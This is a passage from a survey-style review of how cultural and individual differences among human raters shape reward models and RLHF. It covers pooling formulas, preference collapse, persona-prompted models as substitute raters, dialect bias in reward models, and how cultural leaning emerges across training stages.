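Half of the participants received a definition of "extremely offensive language". Regional differences were smaller in this group but did not disappear. This fits earlier evidence that raters given short definitions still apply their own standards.

Some regional differences may also come from who signed up. Participants in China marked far fewer comments as offensive than participants elsewhere, but more than two-thirds of the participants in China were between 30 and 50, compared with less than half in every other country. All participants had to read and write English well, so the study probably understates how much whole populations differ.

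Davani and colleagues suspected that moral views explained more than geography did. Participants completed a questionnaire of 36 statements about six kinds of moral concern, such as loyalty and fairness. Two of these, Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding physical or spiritual contamination), helped explain the regional differences. People who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and the difference for Purity was 0.05 points. A country's average score on either had no significant effect.

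This supports asking raters about their values instead of inferring them from nationality, but moral views leave most of the variation unexplained too, and a difference of 0.14 on a five-point scale is small. The estimated effect of a country's average on Care was larger than the effect for individuals, at 0.27 points, but with only 21 countries the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

A fixed profile of a rater may not capture which parts of their background matter in a particular case. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 crowd workers to judge whether short texts were fair and to explain which parts of their background had affected each judgment. These parts varied from text to text, and some workers imagined how another person would feel instead of drawing on their own experience. The study was too small to measure how common this is. The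 researchers recruited fluent English speakers and excluded two people who answered in Spanish.

Some disagreement comes from individuals rating inconsistently rather than from their values. For *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the same person had rated identical or very similar material more than once. One PRISM participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to an exchange in which a chatbot answered "Hello" with an ordinary greeting and an offer of help. In PRISM, 20 percent of the near-identical pairs received scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The figure was 36 percent in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was, though the paired requests there were less alike.

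The researchers examined 44 PRISM cases in which a person had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. They attributed 25 to the person having no real opinion, as with the greeting. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed a judgment on the spot. For instance, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive the next. In four cases the person seemed to have misread the task, and in only one did they seem to hold a real but unsettled view. The researchers assigned these causes themselves and examined only inconsistent scores, so the proportions do not apply to ratings in general.

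Inconsistent raters can change the result of a vote. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 percent of the requests. They think this suggests that unstable raters make the results too permissive. But a person who scores almost every request near 100 will look very consistent, so the consistency measure may partly select for strict raters. It is still unknown whether removing the inconsistent raters would improve a trained model.

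Raters' demographic and ideological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. If the same is true of their country, inconsistency would blur differences between cultures rather than create them, so it could not explain the results for cultural zones. It could still explain why a particular comment with only a few votes looks culturally sensitive.

The figure of about 5 percent may also understate the role of culture, because the multilevel model adds the same amount to every rating from a given zone. If raters in one zone are stricter about insults to religion but more relaxed about insults to gay people, the two differences cancel out. Culture can therefore have little effect on how strict people are overall but a large effect on how they judge a few subjects. This makes knowing which items need raters from several cultures more useful to developers than estimating one overall effect.

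### Language models as substitute raters

Recruiting people in every quadrant is expensive, so developers have an incentive to predict the missing raters' votes with a language model. Saakyan and colleagues tested this on 7,119 items from D3, CREHate and DICES-990. They trained two models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, on the quadrants' verdicts. They prompted two others, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini-3 Flash, with a description of each quadrant's values and an instruction to answer as its members.

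The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines the share of "unsafe" predictions that are right with the share of unsafe items the model finds. A program that always answers "unsafe" can score well on F1, for example 0.75 if 60 percent of items are unsafe. All four models beat such a program on DICES-990 and CREHate, but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three datasets that covers all four quadrants. They did particularly badly at predicting the secular, survival quadrant and the traditional, self-expression quadrant. All four models are small, so stronger ones might do better, but these results don't support replacing human raters with models like these.

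#### Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

Other studies have tested the same idea with demographic groups. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) asked 23 open models to rate texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, first without an assigned identity and then as a member of a particular group. They compared the spread of each model's ratings with that of real raters, because an average can hide disagreement. In one example, four men and four women gave a comment the same average score, but the men's ratings were all close to the middle of the scale, while the women's ranged from one end to the other.

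With no group specified, the models' ratings were closest overall to those of white and college-educated raters. When models trained to follow instructions, the kind most people use, were told to answer as a Black person, their ratings became less similar to those of Black raters. The effect was largest for offensiveness, where similarity fell by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group seems to have exaggerated or created differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but telling the models to answer as a Black person raised their scores by 0.080. Women hardly differed from the average, yet telling the models to answer as a woman raised their scores by 0.039. Asian raters found emails slightly less polite than the average rater did, but models told to answer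 as an Asian person rated them more polite.

Models without instruction training moved slightly closer to every group, though their ratings were further from human ratings to begin with. The study compared raters of English texts by race, gender, age and education, but not by country, so it is only indirect evidence about national cultures. It does show how a developer could collect model ratings labelled as a minority group's that match that group's actual ratings less closely than the model's ordinary ratings do.

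A more detailed description does not reliably help. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available attributes with five open models on five tasks. Agreement with human raters was usually highest with one to three attributes and lower with all of them. For toxicity, Mistral did best when told only a person's LGBTQ status and political affiliation, which raised its agreement from 0.276 to 0.323 on a version of kappa. For politeness, four of the five models did best with no personal details.

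Short descriptions do better partly because there are more of them to choose from. Eight attributes form 28 pairs but only one complete set, so the best pair has many more chances to score well by luck. Still, on the toxicity task, most of the models did significantly worse with the complete description than with no description. A developer also cannot tell which pair will work without the human ratings that the method is supposed to replace.

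#### Resemblance to raters in different regions

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) address geography more directly in *The Ghost Annotator*. They took four small open models and found the cases where a model's label matched none of the human labels. They built a profile from the model's uncertainty in these cases and compared it with the profiles of D3's raters.

If the models resembled all groups equally, about 25 percent of each group would fall in the quarter of raters most similar to the model. With profiles built from three other datasets, the share across the ten groups tested ranged from about 22 percent for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa to about 29 percent for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The young African men were the largest group, so a shortage of raters in D3 does not explain their low share. Lai and colleagues suspect that the models' training text contains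 too little from sub-Saharan Africa.

The pattern was less stable when the researchers built the profiles from D3 itself. One of the larger models, Llama-3.1-8B, then resembled young men from sub-Saharan Africa slightly more than average. The profiles from the other datasets were also almost identical for all four models. This could mean that the models share a bias, or that the method, which reduces each profile to three numbers, cannot distinguish between them.

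#### Choosing which items need more raters

Saakyan and colleagues found models more promising for the narrower task of picking out comments that people from several cultures should rate. They trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B to separate D3 comments that every quadrant considered safe from those that only one quadrant considered unsafe. Gemma scored 0.72, compared with 0.67 for a program that marks everything as sensitive, and DeBERTa scored 0.71, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

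Even Gemma's modest advantage may be smaller in practice. Half of the test comments were culturally sensitive, compared with about one in ten in D3 as a whole, so a larger share of the comments it flagged in real use would be false alarms. Models trained on D3 also failed to recognise sensitive items in CREHate and DICES-990. A developer with a new kind of material would therefore need ratings from several cultures before a model could help decide where to collect more.

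## How many raters' choices become one score

Developers usually pool all raters' choices before training on them, so recruiting raters from several cultures does not guarantee that each culture influences the finished model. Training can make the model almost never give an answer that three in ten raters prefer, even if the reward model accurately reflects everyone's choices.

### From choices to scores

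Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater chooses A is 50 percent. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is 73 percent. Developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

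Take the user who tells a chatbot about a loss, and let A be a secular reply and B a religious one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 percent of raters choose A nine times in ten and the other 30 percent choose B nine times in ten. The reward model has no information about who made which choice, so it learns only the average:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) also defines a population's preference as the average of the individual raters' probabilities. A preference of 0.66 corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.66 ÷ 0.34), which also happens to be about 0.66.

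This difference is accurate for the pool as a whole but does not match any rater in it. If scores were fitted separately for each group, A would lead by 2.2 in the majority and B would lead by 2.2 in the minority. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call the person described by the pooled scores a "mythical user". The pooled scores would be the same if every rater chose A 66 percent of the time, so they cannot show whether raters share a mild preference or are deeply split.

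### From scores to a trained model

RLHF looks for the language model that maximises this quantity:

average score of the model's answers − β × distance from the starting model

The starting model usually comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the model's probabilities for its answers move away from the starting model's. The smaller β is, the further the model can move from its starting point to get higher scores.

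The best solution has a simple form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also use to derive DPO:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(score ÷ β)

If the starting model writes A and B equally often and β is 1, the odds of A are e^0.66, or 1.94 to 1, and the trained model writes A 66 percent of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds are e^6.6, or about 760 to 1, and the trained model writes A 99.9 percent of the time, so it almost never writes the religious reply, even though every rater's choices counted equally.

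Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this "preference collapse". They show that the trained model is certain to reproduce the raters' split only if β is 1 and the starting model gives each answer equal probability. The table shows the formula's results for other starting points.

| Starting share of A | Share of A, β = 1 | Share of A, β = 0.5 | Share of A, β = 0.1 |
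|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 30% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 66% | 79% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 95% | 97% | 99.99% |

When β is small, the trained model mostly gives the reply the majority of raters chose, almost regardless of the starting model, but when β is 1, the starting model can outweigh the raters. In the top row, 82 percent of the trained model's replies are still religious, although two-thirds of the raters' choices went to the secular reply.

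In practice, a model rarely starts out giving two answers similar probabilities. When Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B, one answer in a pair often had nearly all the probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because each added word makes a text less probable.

The formula describes the result of perfect training. Developers often stop earlier, which reduces the amplification, and its size also depends on the training method. A small β can also be a useful correction if the reward model's scores understate how strongly raters agree. DPO has the same problem as RLHF because it optimises the same objective, and Gölz and colleagues treat the two methods as equivalent.

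### Pooling as a Borda count

When raters compare only two answers, the one they choose more often gets the higher score, but with more answers it may not. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the effects of "hidden context", which is anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. It could be a rater's culture, income or reading of the guidelines.

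They proved that the reward model then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate credit for every rival it beats. Here, an answer's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score, and pairs drawn evenly from all the answers.

Suppose the developer adds C and D, two clumsier religious replies, to the bereavement example. Both groups of raters prefer B to C and C to D, but the majority ranks A first and the minority ranks it last. Each rater follows their own ranking nine times in ten.

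| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 66% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| B | 34% | – | 90% | 90% | 71% |
| C | 34% | 10% | – | 90% | 45% |
| D | 34% | 10% | 10% | – | 18% |

B now has the highest score, although A still beats every other reply head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count. B overtook A because it easily beats two replies that nobody ranked first, not because any rater changed their mind about A and B.

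Pooling favours the minority's reply here, so it is not simply majority rule. The scores depend on which answers the developer offers as well as on who rates them, and raters cannot vote for an answer that no model wrote.

Raters can also gain by misreporting. If the majority picked C and D over B despite preferring B, B's average would fall to 34 percent and A would win again. Contractors have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might do it.

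A Borda count records the order of people's preferences better than their strength. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom have well-off parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for poorer students. Because the applicants who find this information slightly annoying outnumber those who badly need it, the chatbot learns to leave it out.

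The bereavement example has the same weakness. If the minority felt so strongly that they chose B 999 times in 1,000, the pooled preference for A would fall only from 66 to 63 percent. But if each person's scores were fitted separately and were comparable across people, the average score difference would now favour B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average strength of preference from comparisons alone. But the pooled ranking normally matches the ranking by average strength if hidden differences scatter opinions in the same way for every answer. They also note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so giving those preferences less weight is sometimes an advantage.

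### Alternatives and their costs

One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, changes the voting rule. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. In the four-reply example, it would choose A, so adding clumsy replies would no longer change the winner.

Gölz and colleagues compared the methods by their distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average that the method achieves. Some distortion is unavoidable when each user makes only one comparison. If people choose an ideal answer over a worthless one 99.3 percent of the time, every method has a distortion of at least about 2.5. Nash learning achieves this minimum. RLHF's distortion is at least about twice as high when people choose very consistently, and much higher still when the model must stay near its starting point.

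These results apply to the least favourable populations, not typical ones. They also concern the average user, so they do not guarantee good outcomes for minorities. In the example, Nash learning without a penalty for moving away from the starting model would give everyone the secular reply.

#### Matching the raters' split

Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with one that favours variety, so that the trained model would write A 66 percent of the time and B 34 percent. With their basic version, one small model produced nonsense and Llama-2-7B sometimes repeated a single word. A modified version applies the new penalty only to answers that the starting model was already fairly likely to write. It brought Llama-2-7B's answers 29 percent closer to the reward model's preferences on the researchers' measure, but it does not protect kinds of answer that the starting model rarely writes.

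Matching also leaves the choice of reply to chance. In the example, 56 percent of users would get the reply their group usually prefers, compared with 70 percent after preference collapse. The minority would do better under matching and the majority worse, because the model would still have no information about which group a user belonged to.

#### Using information about groups

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) divides methods for handling diverse preferences into those that use information about the raters and those that replace the single score with a distribution. A method that uses raters' groups could give religious users response B and secular users response A. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) supports separating the groups by proving that RLHF with a single reward cannot align a model with sufficiently diverse preferences.

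*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for training one model that adapts its answers to the groups a user belongs to. The method extends the guarantee of Nash learning to every group at once, even when groups overlap. In a test that used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, the distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. A distortion of 1.28 means that the best fixed mix of coffees for that group would have satisfied it 28 percent more.

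The developer must choose the groups in advance and know each person's membership, both in training and when the model answers. A chatbot that grouped users by religion, for example, would have to ask for their religion or infer it. Small groups also make data collection more expensive, since a group with 1 percent of users requires about ten times as many comparisons in total as one with 10 percent. Grouping helps only if the members of each group want similar things. Most variation in values lies within countries, so grouping users by nationality might achieve little.

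#### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, a method that needs no group labels. The reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, described, for instance, by an average and a spread. Developers can treat a wide spread as a sign that people may disagree about the answer.

They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The models had no information about which standard applied. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher in 25 percent of tests with prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Using the low end of the range instead of the middle cut this to 13 percent in the better version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent.

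The hidden difference in this test was the raters' instructions, not their culture. Caution may be the wrong response to cultural disagreement, because a system that marks down every answer with a wide spread of scores could reject both the religious and the secular reply in favour of a bland one that nobody likes much.

Comparisons alone also do not determine the averages or the spreads, because doubling all of them leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* addresses this by adding rough labels of each answer's quality, which developers would have to collect.

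*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead uses several reward models, weighted so that the share of models scoring one answer above another matches the share of raters who prefer it. This also works without group labels, but infinitely many combinations of groups could have produced the same pooled choices, so the reward models may not correspond to any real culture. The developer must still decide which of them should guide the reply to a particular user.

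### Reward models and African American Language

These arguments concern what a reward model would learn under ideal conditions. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 existing reward models on African American Language, the dialect that raters in earlier studies had often marked as offensive.

Researchers used software to rewrite 1,843 test items, each with a request, a better answer and a worse one, in the dialect's grammar and spelling. All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often in the rewritten items. The average drop was 4 percentage points, and for 12 of the models it was larger than chance would explain. One model correctly favoured a refusal to reveal a partner's phone PIN in the original item, but favoured the answer that gave a PIN when the same request and answers were in the dialect.

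Mire and colleagues also compared the scores for the dialect and mainstream versions of the same text. When software had done the rewriting, all the reward models scored the mainstream version higher. They scored mainstream replies higher even when the request was in the dialect, so training with these scores would push a chatbot away from the user's way of writing.

The result was much less clear for 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people. Six reward models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the dialect version higher, and two showed no clear difference. The software may therefore have lowered the scores by producing awkward sentences, and dialect speakers had rated one part of it only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. But the human texts were mostly social media posts with no request attached, which reward models don't normally score. The evidence for lower accuracy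 on the dialect is stronger than the evidence for generally lower scores, though both the accuracy test and the test of replies used the software's rewrites.

Mire and colleagues suggest that the dialect's rarity in preference data may be part of the cause. It is also unclear how a chatbot should respond. They cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

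### CARB, a test of cultural awareness

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a broader test called CARB. It covers ten cultures, each represented by a language, including Arabic, Thai, German and English. Its 8,576 questions concern everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and idioms. Those on values come from the World Values Survey.

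For each question, a reward model must pick the one suitable answer out of four, so guessing would score 25 percent. Language models wrote the suitable answers using accurate notes on the culture, and the unsuitable ones using notes that did not match it. Human checkers agreed on more than 80 percent of a sample.

Qwen3-235B, a general language model prompted to act as a judge, scored highest, with 76.5 percent. Such models took seven of the top ten places. The best conventional reward model, which outputs only a number, came fifth with 73.0 percent. Scores were highest on safety and lowest on values, where they also varied most between cultures.

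Some reward models seemed to rely on superficial clues. The researchers changed the central cultural fact in an answer, and separately removed the culture's name, changed the language or rephrased the sentence. The best models' scores changed most when the fact changed, while weaker models' scores changed more with the wording. A chatbot trained on the weaker models might learn to mention a culture often without describing it accurately.

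CARB scores also predicted how useful a reward model would be in training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a language model with each of 17 reward models, and CARB scores explained more than 60 percent of the variation in results on cultural tests, compared with less than 10 percent for scores on a general multilingual test. They set β at 0.05 in these runs, so values far below 1 occur in practice, though their training method also rescales the scores. GPT-4o helped write CARB's questions and graded some of the cultural tests, which may have strengthened the link between CARB scores and the cultural test results.

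Their proposed remedy, Think-as-Locals, trains a language model to write criteria suited to the culture before it judges the answers. Training rewards the model for the correct verdict, with a further reward if its criteria make that verdict more probable. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions, this raised a small Qwen model's score from 62.6 to 78.8 percent, above that of the much larger Qwen3-235B. However, an existing method reached 75.5 percent when the researchers retrained it with a comparable set-up, so much of the gain seems to come from the training data rather than the written criteria.

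CARB assumes that each question has one suitable answer per culture. This is reasonable for an idiom or a holiday custom, but much less so for a question about values that divides people within a country. A reward model could get a perfect score on CARB by learning each country's typical opinion and still fail to reflect the views of minorities there.

### Values inherited from the underlying language model

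Developers usually build a reward model by adapting an existing language model, so its scores may reflect that model as well as the raters' choices. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

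Reward models based on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual goals, such as "success", while those based on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". An earlier comparison used two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest. The researchers found the same difference in the underlying language models before any preference training.

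They then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. With around 100,000, it largely disappeared, but both models still differed from Qwen, which leaned even further towards relationships than Gemma. Another team's reward models still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because the team's training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

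One-word answers are a narrow test, and the study compared model families, not cultures. Still, it shows that the underlying language model can influence the result of RLHF twice, as the starting point for training and through the reward model's scores. Collecting a few thousand comparisons from a small culture would probably leave much of that influence in place.

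## At which training stage a model's cultural leaning appears

A finished chatbot's cultural leaning could come from web text, from the example answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or from preference data. If most of the leaning is present before raters compare any answers, recruiting more varied raters will do little to remove it. To find where the leaning appears, researchers test copies of the same model saved before and after each stage. Their results depend partly on how they measure it.

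### Ways to measure a leaning

Researchers often measure a model's cultural leaning by giving it survey questions that people in many countries have answered, then comparing the probabilities it gives each option with the shares of people who chose it. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) used a similar method with a survey based on the work of Geert Hofstede, a psychologist who compared countries on dimensions such as individualism. When they did not specify a culture, most of the eight models they tested came closest to the United States.

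Survey answers are easy to score, but people rarely ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, so other researchers let the model write freely and then classify the text. *Which Cultural Lens Do Models Adopt?* (2025) uses 4,000 prompts that ask for interview scripts in different cultural settings, and checks whether the model writes as an insider or an outsider. However, the classifier is usually a language model, which may have leanings of its own.

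Researchers can also ask a question that doesn't specify a place, such as which dances are traditional, and tally the countries the model picks. Knowledge tests instead measure how accurately a model answers. *WikiOriginQA* (2026) found that models were more accurate when a fact came from an English article or had spread into English, but the paper cautions that facts with no English article may simply be harder.

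These methods can give different results because a model may have the most accurate information about one country, answer surveys most like people in another, and use a third most often in its examples. Luther and Brown found that models matched Japanese survey answers poorly even when told to represent Japan. Another study, described below, found that models mentioned Japan more than any other foreign country. A chatbot can often mention tea ceremonies and still answer questions about work and authority differently from people in Japan.

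### Models before and after alignment

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compares nine small models: two trained only on web text (Llama 2 and Mistral), three that had also gone through SFT, and four finished chatbots. The paper uses "alignment" to mean SFT and preference training together.

#### English dialects

The researchers first used transcripts of a word game played by speakers of American, Nigerian or Indian English. One player describes a secret word without using certain related words, and the other tries to guess it. The model reads the transcript up to the correct guess and has to name the word.

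The two base models, trained only on web text, were correct about 5 and 8 percent of the time, regardless of dialect. The table shows the gain in percentage points for two models that other developers made by applying SFT to Mistral.

| Speakers | Mistral SFT | OpenChat 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 29.3 | 36.3 |
| Nigerian | 20.3 | 27.9 |
| Indian | 15.2 | 20.3 |

Every group gained, but the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1 points. Preference training had a much smaller effect. The only clear change was a further gain for American English in Zephyr, a chatbot made from Mistral SFT.

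The base models' small gap between dialects is weak evidence that they treated the dialects equally, because a model that fails on more than nine in ten transcripts has little room to do worse on any one dialect. SFT may have taught the models to play the game and so revealed a difference that came from the web text.

#### Other languages

Alignment also had unplanned benefits in other languages, although the developers had mostly set out to build English chatbots. In a reading comprehension test in nine languages, including Arabic, Swahili and Telugu, most models improved in most languages and none became significantly worse in any.

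Results were more mixed when the models had to find the answer to a question in a passage. Tülu, a chatbot built on Llama 2, and Starling, built on Mistral, improved in most of the nine languages, while Zephyr became significantly worse in six. All four chatbots did worse in Bengali.

The example answers are a likely explanation. About 13 percent of Tülu's SFT data turned out to be in languages other than English, mostly because it included conversations shared by ChatGPT users. Zephyr's data was 99.9 percent English. Tülu's data had only 71 examples in Bengali, and Zephyr's had none. Ryan and colleagues did not train the models, so they could not test this explanation by changing the language mix. But a small share of multilingual examples seems to have helped many languages without reducing performance in English, which had Tülu's largest gain in reading comprehension.

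#### Opinions of countries and about countries

To compare opinions, the researchers chose 245 survey questions that people in each of seven countries had answered. They measured how similar each model's answers were to each country's, with 100 percent meaning an identical spread of answers, and compared this with the model's similarity to the United States.

Before alignment, Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigeria than to the United States. The aligned version, Llama 2 Chat, was 3.5 points closer to the United States. The gap in favour of the United States grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points relative to Jordan, and from 1.4 to 3.1 relative to China. The other models changed in a similar way, but there was no clear change relative to Germany, Australia or Brazil. Each figure is the difference between a model's similarity to the United States and its similarity to another country, so the gap with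 Jordan could have grown even if the model's answers had also become more like Jordan's.

The comparison cannot show how much of this came from human raters. Llama 2 Chat was the only one of the four chatbots whose preference data came from people; GPT-4 judged the answers for the other three. Meta had not released the version of Llama 2 Chat that had gone through SFT but not preference training.

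Ryan and colleagues also tested the reward model that Starling's developers had used. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, it ranked the United States above every country except Morocco. Its ranking correlated closely (0.93) with Americans' views of other countries in a 2017 Gallup poll.

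Starling's own ranking of countries was close to those of the other models built on Mistral and had little in common with the reward model's. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions about countries seldom came up in preference training, so the reward model did not change how the chatbot answered them. A biased reward model therefore matters most on subjects that appear in the training prompts. On other subjects, the chatbot may keep whatever it learned from web text.

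### How much cultural content each stage contains

A model learns most of its facts about a culture from web text. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, note that only about 40 percent of documents in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, are in English, but English makes up a much larger share of models' training data. They found that a model's understanding of the culture associated with a language rises with the logarithm of the amount of training in that language. For example, if a tenfold increase in Japanese training adds five points to a score, adding another five requires a further tenfold increase. Extra training in English doesn't substitute for training in the culture's language.

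In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) looked at what later training stages add. They used a language model to tag 5.6 million items from public datasets by whether each contained anything specific to a culture, such as a festival, a local custom or a political opinion tied to a place.

| Stage | Dataset | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | CulturaX | 65% |
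| SFT | Dolci Instruct | 12% |
| Preference data | UltraFeedback | 18% |
| Training in reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

The paper describes a steady decline in the share of items with cultural content through the training stages, but the share is larger in the preference data than in the SFT data. The difference is mostly due to subject matter, since mathematics makes up about 42 percent of the tagged SFT items and 4 percent of the preference items. Within the humanities and arts, the share with cultural content falls from 49 percent in the SFT data to 36 percent in the preference data.

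The drop after web text is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Sahu and colleagues tagged whole documents from the web but only users' requests from the later datasets, and a long document has more room to mention a place or custom. They also sampled 100,000 web documents in English and 10,000 in each of the other languages, so the sample is far more multilingual than a typical model's training data. Human taggers did not agree closely on what counts as cultural. In English, agreement among three of them was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

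Training data with little explicit cultural content can still influence a model's cultural leaning. A request for advice about a quarrel with a parent may mention no country, yet the example answer has to favour either independence or duty. Sahu and colleagues would have counted such an item as cultural only if the request itself contained a cultural signal. Their figures are therefore better evidence of how often a model can learn about cultures than of which values it learns.

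A training experiment in the same paper suggests that models also learn poorly from the cultural content they do get. The researchers trained a small multilingual model on SFT data with and without labels for features such as place, subject and type of cultural content. The version trained with labels scored 8 points higher on a test of social norms in different countries and 6 points higher on a test of stereotyping, but 1 point lower on everyday cultural knowledge. Giving an already trained model more of the culturally tagged examples hardly helped, and lowered its mathematics score by 5 points.

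### Example answers compared with preference data

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, further trained four small base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and tested them at many points during training. At each point, a model answered 550 questions five times each, on 11 disputed topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or took no side. Two of the researchers agreed with 92 percent of a sample of 100 of its judgments.

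The choice of SFT data had a rapid and large effect. The WildChat dataset consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72 percent of its relevant answers were neutral. Training the smallest Llama model on it raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. The Alpaca dataset consists of computer-generated tasks and answers, and 67 percent of its relevant answers were supportive. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15 and barely changed the probability of a neutral one.

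Both datasets were meant only to teach models to follow instructions, but their examples also contained opinions, including views on immigration.

The researchers next trained these models on two popular preference datasets. They used PPO, the usual reinforcement learning method in RLHF, as well as DPO and a variant called SimPO. They conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no" change in values. This fits some results but not all. With one of the datasets, support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, more than the change Alpaca caused on immigration. On abortion, no change exceeded 0.13.

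Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small effect to the similarity of the candidate answers. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected answers took much the same position and differed in length, tone or style. When a rater picks the clearer of two neutral answers, that choice does not train the model to be less neutral.

To test this explanation, the researchers created 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The effect now depended heavily on the training method. When the supportive answer was always chosen, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 in the smallest Llama model, SimPO by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. When the opposing answer was chosen, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, because the model started out more supportive.

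PPO probably had so little effect because of the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. When the researchers weakened the penalty, the model's values changed more. Preference training might therefore still cause a large shift in values if a company used a weak penalty and answers that expressed clearly different values.

These results also do not show that human feedback has little effect overall. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained with human feedback. When another developer uses those answers for SFT, its model may pick up the preferences of OpenAI's raters by imitating the answers. An experiment that treats everything learned in SFT as separate from human feedback will not count this indirect effect.

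The study is also limited as evidence about culture because it tracked positions on political topics, not resemblance to any country, and did not examine how the base models had acquired their initial positions.

### Changing the mix of opinions

Bhatia and colleagues compared datasets that differed in many ways at once. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied only the balance of opinions in the training data. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from American surveys and kept those on which two groups, differing in party, education or religion, had different majority answers. For each pair of groups, they made 11 training sets, in which the share of answers matching the first group's majority ran from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten percentage points.

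They scored each model by how often its answers matched each group's majority:

agreement = matches with group 1 ÷ (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, matching the first group on 72, the second on 18 and neither on 10. Its agreement score is 72 ÷ 90, or 0.8. A score of 0.5 would mean it matched the two groups equally often.

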